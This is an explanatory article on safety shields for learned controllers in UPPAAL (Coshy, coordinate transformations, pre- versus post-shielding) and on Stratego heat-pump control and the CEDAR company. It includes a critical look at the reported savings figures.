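The shields in the 2023 paper were computed outside UPPAAL, with code written for each model. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, again including Jensen, built the method into the tool and described it in *UPPAAL COSHY* (2025). The user writes a query such as `acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop`, followed by the range of each variable and the number of cells. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* states that this query uses approximation techniques, unlike the exact `control` query for timed games.

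Coshy can handle almost any UPPAAL model, including models that call C code. The time between decisions may also vary, because each simulation runs until the controller next gets to choose. In one version of the ball model, the player acts after a random interval of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, and the resulting shield differs slightly from the original.

This generality makes the treatment of chance less thorough. The tool cannot reliably detect which parts of a model are random, so it draws outcomes at random and repeats each simulation $m$ times, rather than sampling random quantities systematically or looking for the worst case. With the settings used for the walker, $n = 4$ and $m = 20$, it runs 320 simulations per cell and action. If each simulation has a 1 percent chance of ending in a particular cell, there is about a 4 percent chance that all 320 will miss it.

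Random sampling also lets Coshy handle unbounded distributions, such as the normal distribution. If normally distributed noise affected every variable, any cell could reach any other, so an exact calculation would classify no cell as safe. Sampling misses the rarest outcomes, so it may still produce a shield, but that shield can at best make failure unlikely.

Two of the user's choices can also make a shield unsafe. One is which variables to leave out of the grid to save time. Coshy sets each omitted variable to its initial value. This is harmless for the clock that times the player's decisions, which is always zero when the player acts. But if a user left out the front car's speed in a cruise-control model, Coshy would simulate every situation as if that car were still moving at its initial speed.

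The other choice is how to treat states outside the grid. By default, Coshy stops with an error if a simulation leaves the grid. The user can instead declare everything outside safe or unsafe, or have Coshy classify it by sampling states there. For the ball, treating the outside as safe is reasonable, because only very high or fast balls leave the grid and these are in no danger of stopping. Automatic sampling classified the outside as unsafe, because the samples included impossible states such as a stopped ball at a height of 22 metres. The resulting shield forbids hits that would make the ball too fast for the grid.

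A shield for the ball has 1,430,000 cells, which is a lot to store on a small embedded controller. An algorithm therefore merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger rectangles. It extends a rectangle in one dimension at a time until it would include a cell with different actions or cut another rectangle awkwardly. For the ball, this took 53 seconds and left 2,972 regions. The program can store the regions as a decision tree, which finds the allowed actions by comparing one variable at a time with a fixed number. The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original, so this step adds no new error.

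The authors tested the Coshy shields in 10,000 runs each and found no violations. By the formula above, the probability of failure is below 0.053 percent, which matches the paper's own interval for the ball, from 0 to 0.00053. The shields are therefore at least 99.947 percent safe, though the paper's text has 99.47 percent, apparently because a digit is missing. This evidence is about a hundred times weaker than that of 2023, which came from a hundred times as many runs.

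### Choosing better coordinates

Many cells are necessary only because the grid fits the system badly. In free flight, the ball follows a curve through the plane of heights and velocities that cuts across the cells at an angle. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024), which Jensen did not co-author, replaces height with mechanical energy, given by $9.81p + \tfrac12 v^2$ for a ball of mass 1. Energy stays constant in free flight, so the ball moves parallel to the edges of the cells. Velocity has to remain the second coordinate because, with energy and height, the algorithm could not distinguish a rising ball from a falling one and marked every cell unsafe.

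The new grid needed 650 cells instead of 520,000, and the computation took 1.3 seconds. The paper compares this with the 19 minutes from 2023, but that time was for a grid of 3.6 million cells. Coshy later produced a similar shield with 1,300 cells in 5 seconds. This shield has twice as many cells because Coshy also separates states in which the ball has stopped from those in which it is moving.

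Brorholt and colleagues proved that a shield computed in the new coordinates is also safe in the old ones. As before, the proof requires exact arrows, but their experiments used samples. Finding good coordinates also takes some insight. For a pole balanced on a cart, they knew of no suitable conserved quantity, so they calculated only three steps of the game on a coarse grid, fitted a cubic curve to the edges of the safe area, and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400, a much smaller gain than for the ball.

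### What every shield assumes

Even an exact shield guarantees safety only within its model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), makes this one of its main points. If the model wrongly marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will not keep the system out of it. The safety property must also describe the real danger. A shield can keep a drone out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but it cannot ensure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle.

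The shield also needs an accurate reading of the current state to look up the right cell. If a sensor reports the ball slightly too high, the shield may use a neighbouring cell and let the player wait when only a hit is safe. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can sometimes deal with incomplete observations by allowing fewer actions. In general, though, finding good strategies for partially observable systems is hard or even undecidable.

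Brorholt and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a model, because engineers can usually derive one from first principles and express what they do not know as probabilities. This is reasonable for a ball or an electrical circuit, where the physics is well understood. But as with the reading times in the newspaper example, safety depends on the range of possible outcomes, not on their probabilities. In the model, the ball loses at most 15 percent of its speed per bounce, so if a real ball lost 20 percent, the shield might let the player wait too long. Probabilities also cannot account for an influence that the engineers left out of the model.

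## Shielded controllers in tests and heat pumps in homes

In the 2025 paper on UPPAAL Coshy, Brorholt and colleagues also combined a shield with learning, using the bouncing ball. They first trained a strategy only to minimize the number of hits. It never hit the ball, which was optimal for that objective, and the ball stopped in all 10,000 test runs. They then trained a second strategy with the same objective and with a shield in place during training. It used about 34.6 hits per 120 seconds, and the ball did not stop in any of 10,000 runs.

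Choosing randomly among the permitted actions also kept the ball going, but with more hits than necessary. The unshielded strategy from 2023 needed about 48 hits and was still unsafe. Here the shielded strategy was safer and needed fewer hits, although the comparison is rough because the two versions of the model differ slightly.

### Penalties, post-shields and pre-shields

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues tested whether a shield works better when applied during training or only afterwards. They used the ball and the walker, plus three models closer to engineering practice.

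The first is a version of the cruise control described earlier. Each car can accelerate, brake or keep its speed, and both can reverse. If the controlled car is standing still and the car in front backs towards it at high speed, the shield allows it only to reverse. Sampling made the earlier manual work unnecessary.

The converter model describes an industrial circuit that raises 10 volts to 15. The controller switches between storing energy in a coil and releasing it. It must keep the output within half a volt of the target and should switch as rarely as possible. In the oil-pump model, also from industry, a pump fills a tank while a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with some random variation. The tank must neither overflow nor run low, and a lower level causes less wear. Once the pump stops, it must stay off for two seconds, so the shield prevents the controller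 from stopping it when the tank could run low in that time.

For each model, the researchers trained unshielded agents with a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for violating the safety property. They used the same penalties to train agents that would later get a post-shield, which overrides unsafe choices only after training. Agents with a pre-shield could choose only safe actions from the start. The penalties counted during training but not in the final costs. The researchers repeated training and testing ten times for each setting, with 1,000 test runs each time, and reported the averages.

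Unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest costs, but they violated the safety property. Higher penalties reduced the violations without guaranteeing safety. Pre-shielded agents did better than post-shielded ones. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a shield may learn a plan that depends on unsafe actions. When the post-shield blocks one of these, the rest of the plan may no longer make sense. A pre-shielded agent learns to plan using only the actions the shield allows.

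The bouncing ball example shows how this can worsen performance. An agent trained without a penalty never hits the ball, so a post-shield makes every hit, at the last safe moment, when the ball has usually stopped rising. In the model, hitting a falling ball gives it a downward speed of 4 metres per second, which adds at most 8 units of energy for a ball of mass 1. Hitting a ball that is rising at 5 metres per second adds between about 24 and 28 units, because it sends the ball down faster than it came up. A pre-shielded learner can learn that hitting the ball while it rises adds more energy, but a post-shield has no information about the objective being optimised. The pre-shielded strategy was also much simpler and took less training, because the learner did not explore unsafe states.

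In cruise control, when the shield blocks one of the three actions, the controller still needs a rule for choosing between the other two. The researchers compared several rules for an agent trained for 12,000 runs with a penalty of 10. A lower cost means the car follows more closely.

| How the controller chooses a safe action | Cost | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random choice | 11,371 | 13.50 |
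| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, agent's preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | not applicable |

Even the best post-shielded version had a 56 percent higher cost than the pre-shielded one. It also needed the most interventions, probably because the safe action with the lowest cost keeps the car close to the one in front, where the shield soon has to intervene again.

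Following the agent's preference led to a 1.1 percent higher cost than choosing at random, although the paper prints this as a 1.1 percent fall. The rise is small, but it fits the explanation for why post-shields are weak. The agent's cost estimates assume that it can later take actions that the shield will block, so they are a poor guide to which safe action is best.

### A controller that plans around the price of electricity

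Jensen has taken the learning method furthest in domestic heating. A heated floor stores warmth for hours, so a heat pump can run when electricity is cheap and pause when it is expensive. In Denmark, electricity prices change every hour and are known a day ahead. *End-to-End Heat-Pump Control Using Continuous Time Stochastic Modelling and Uppaal Stratego* (Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) presents a controller that uses these prices, developed for a simulated version of a four-room, 150-square-metre experimental house. Each room keeps an ordinary thermostat that opens a hot-water valve below 22 °C. The controller sets only the heat pump's power, choosing off or one of ten levels every 15 minutes.

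To plan ahead, the controller needs to know how the house warms up and cools down. Hasrat and colleagues describe each room by three temperatures: the air $T_r$, the heated floor $T_h$ and the surrounding walls $T_e$. The air temperature follows

$$\frac{dT_r}{dt} = \alpha_h (T_h - T_r) + \alpha_e (T_e - T_r) + \alpha_s S$$

where $S$ is the heat from sunlight. Two similar equations describe the floor and the walls. The coefficients $\alpha$ state how quickly heat flows from one part to another, and they differ from house to house. A statistical program called CTSM-R finds the values that best fit recorded data, in this case five days of data from a detailed simulation of the house. This took less than seven minutes per room. In three of the rooms, the average error in the predicted temperature was below 1 °C. The living room did worse because the model did not include heat from cooking.

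Stratego then combines this model with the weather forecast and electricity prices. It simulates the next 12 hours 600 times and uses Q-learning to find a low-cost strategy, which takes up to 15 minutes on one processor core. The strategy maps the time, the room temperatures and the outdoor temperature to a power level. The controller applies it to new measurements every 15 minutes for six hours, and Stratego computes the next strategy towards the end of that period. Frequent recalculation limits the effect of wrong forecasts. It also corrects errors in the floor and wall temperatures, which the controller estimates by simulation because the house has no sensors for them.

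### Comfort has a price but no limit

The strategy minimises a weighted sum of money and discomfort over the planning period:

$$F = \int \Bigl( (1-W)\,\text{cost}(t) + W \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (T_g - T_i(t))^2} \Bigr)\,dt$$

Here $T_g$ is the target of 22 °C, $T_i$ is the temperature in room $i$, and $W$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user can set. A scaling factor makes the two terms comparable. No temperature is forbidden. The learning query does not use `under` to apply a safe strategy, so this controller has no shield. If $W$ is zero, the controller turns off all heat, for the same reason that the unshielded ball player never hits the ball.

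Hasrat and colleagues write that the penalty in the formula grows with the square of the deviation, but the square root undoes this. If every room is four degrees too cold for one hour, the penalty is the same as if every room were one degree too cold for four hours. The penalty is also the same whether a room is too warm or too cold by a given amount.

A penalty is a reasonable way to handle ordinary comfort, since a slightly cold room is unpleasant but not dangerous. A hard limit of 22 °C might also be impossible to meet on a very cold day, and then no safe strategy would exist. But the penalty does not protect against frozen pipes or a home that is dangerously cold for a frail resident. A shield could set a lower limit for such cases, but it would be hard to compute with the grid method. The four rooms have twelve temperatures in total, so even ten cells per dimension would give a trillion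 cells. Eight of these temperatures are not measured, so the controller could not know for certain which cell the house was in.

### What the savings figures compare

In *A toolchain for domestic heat-pump control using Uppaal Stratego* (2023), Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues extended the tests from one week to four, using weather from January to April 2018 and electricity prices from autumn 2022. They also tried looser temperature targets and a stronger competitor, weather compensation, an industry-standard method that adjusts the temperature of the heating water to the temperature outside.

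*Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building*, by Hasrat, Andersen, Jensen and colleagues, studied six occupied apartments in northern Denmark that share a heat pump, a hot-water tank and a valve that mixes hot and cold water. The researchers fitted their thermal model to sensor data from the building but tested the controller only in simulation.

| Simulated test | Compared with | Reduction in heating cost |
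|---|---|---|
| House, one week in February (2022 paper) | On/off control | 33–34% |
| House, four weeks, target of 22 °C | On/off control | 39% |
| House, four weeks, no penalty within 0.5 °C of the target | On/off control | 46% |
| House, four weeks, target of 19 °C at night and when residents are out | On/off control | 49% |
| House, four weeks, target of 22 °C | Weather compensation | 8–26% |
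| Six apartments, one week in January | Weather compensation | 43% |

These reductions are for comfort levels treated as comparable in the papers, and they depend heavily on the choice of $W$. In the 2022 test, the version with realistic computing time saved 33 percent at $W = 0.4$, with 6 percent more discomfort than on/off control. At $W = 0.5$, it saved 30 percent with 15 percent less discomfort. At $W = 0.1$, it saved 61 percent, but discomfort was almost 13 times as high.

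The 39 percent figure also depends on hindsight. For each of the four weeks, it uses the cheapest setting that turned out to be at least as comfortable as on/off control, but a resident would have to choose the setting in advance. The setting $W = 0.4$ met the comfort condition every week, and its published costs total 2,569 Danish kroner, compared with 3,975 for on/off control. That is a saving of 35 percent, so the effect of hindsight is modest.

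The choice of controller to compare against matters more. On/off control runs the pump at full power or not at all and ignores prices and forecasts. The saving over weather compensation, which the researchers had tuned to the house, was 23 to 26 percent in the colder months and 8 percent in the warmest. Comfort also improved by 1 to 16 percent. For a home that already has well-adjusted weather compensation, these figures are a better guide than the 39 percent figure.

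The 43 percent saving in the apartments was also measured against weather compensation, but weather compensation was a weaker baseline there than in the house. In the apartment simulation, it was only 2 to 4 percent cheaper than on/off control. Stratego reduced the week's cost from 217.5 to 124 kroner, partly by cutting the pump's electricity use by 31 percent and partly by using electricity at cheaper times.

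The apartments also received about 30 percent less heat than with weather compensation, and less heat would normally make them cooler. Their discomfort score stayed the same, possibly because they had been too warm before, which the formula also counts as discomfort. The floors and walls may also have released stored heat that would have had to be replaced in a longer test. These effects are hard to distinguish from a lasting saving in a week-long simulation.

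Another limitation of all these tests is that the simulated building follows essentially the same thermal equations that the controller uses for planning. The researchers added errors to the weather forecast and hid the floor and wall temperatures, but they did not test how much a poor model of the building reduces the savings. The apartment study shows that models become outdated. A model fitted to three weeks in March had an average error of about 0.3 °C over those weeks. By mid-April, the error for one apartment had exceeded 1 °C over a seven-day period, and the other apartments passed 1 °C at different times over the next ten months. Hasrat and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the model every six weeks.

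### CEDAR and the move into homes

Aalborg University announced the first results in October 2022, reporting savings of up to 30 percent in a virtual house. Jensen was more cautious about real homes, where old mechanical thermostats limit what the controller can do. He said the group hoped and believed it could cut costs there by 10 to 30 percent and would now demonstrate this in practice. He expected larger savings with a tank that stores hot water heated at night. Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues later added such a tank to the simulated house in *Modelling of Hot Water Buffer Tank and Mixing Loop*.

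Two months after the announcement, Jensen received an InnoExplorer grant from Innovation Fund Denmark to develop the system, according to Aalborg University's *Peter Gjøl Jensen receives grant to develop innovative heat pump system* (2022). The project was called CEDAR. The Heat Pumping Technologies Annex 56 information sheet *CEDAR* describes the aim as an "install-and-forget" system for existing homes, with inexpensive sensors and a small computer that does the calculations on site. It reports savings of up to 30 to 40 percent compared with a simple controller in virtual houses, and lists validating these results as a project task.

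Jensen and Kenneth Yrke Jørgensen, both from Aalborg University, founded the company CEDAR in 2024, and the university licensed the technology to it. In *CEDAR* (2024), a profile for the university's technology transfer office, Andersen cites preliminary savings of up to 50 percent without giving the conditions. The same figure appears in the title of a talk by Jensen and Jiří Srba, Ingeniøren's *AI-Optimized heat pumps* (2025). In November 2025, Witten wrote that under ideal conditions the system can roughly halve the electricity cost of running a heat pump.

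Neither Andersen nor Witten gives metered savings from customers' homes. The closest published match is the 49 percent saving for the simulated house, which was relative to on/off control and required residents to accept 19 °C at night and while they were out. Hasrat and colleagues write in the apartment study that CEDAR runs an improved version of their system in several real homes, but they give only projected savings of 2,000 to 5,000 kroner a year for a moderately modern household. The equipment and setup cost about 3,200 kroner, so the system would pay for itself in one to two years. A field test would have to show how much the same home would have spent with its old controller in the same weather, and whether it stayed as warm.

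"It's easy enough to save money - just turn off the heat pump," Jensen told Witten, adding that the point was to save without losing comfort. He also said that good technology had not been enough to reach customers. The company first expected to sell software to heat-pump manufacturers but ended up building a complete small system that also monitors the pump and collects data. Jensen found that no two houses or families are the same, so each home needs its own optimisation. He also learned that other groups besides homeowners have an interest in the system. Service technicians want a warning before a pump breaks down, manufacturers want pumps to last longer, and grid operators want to move consumption away from peak hours.
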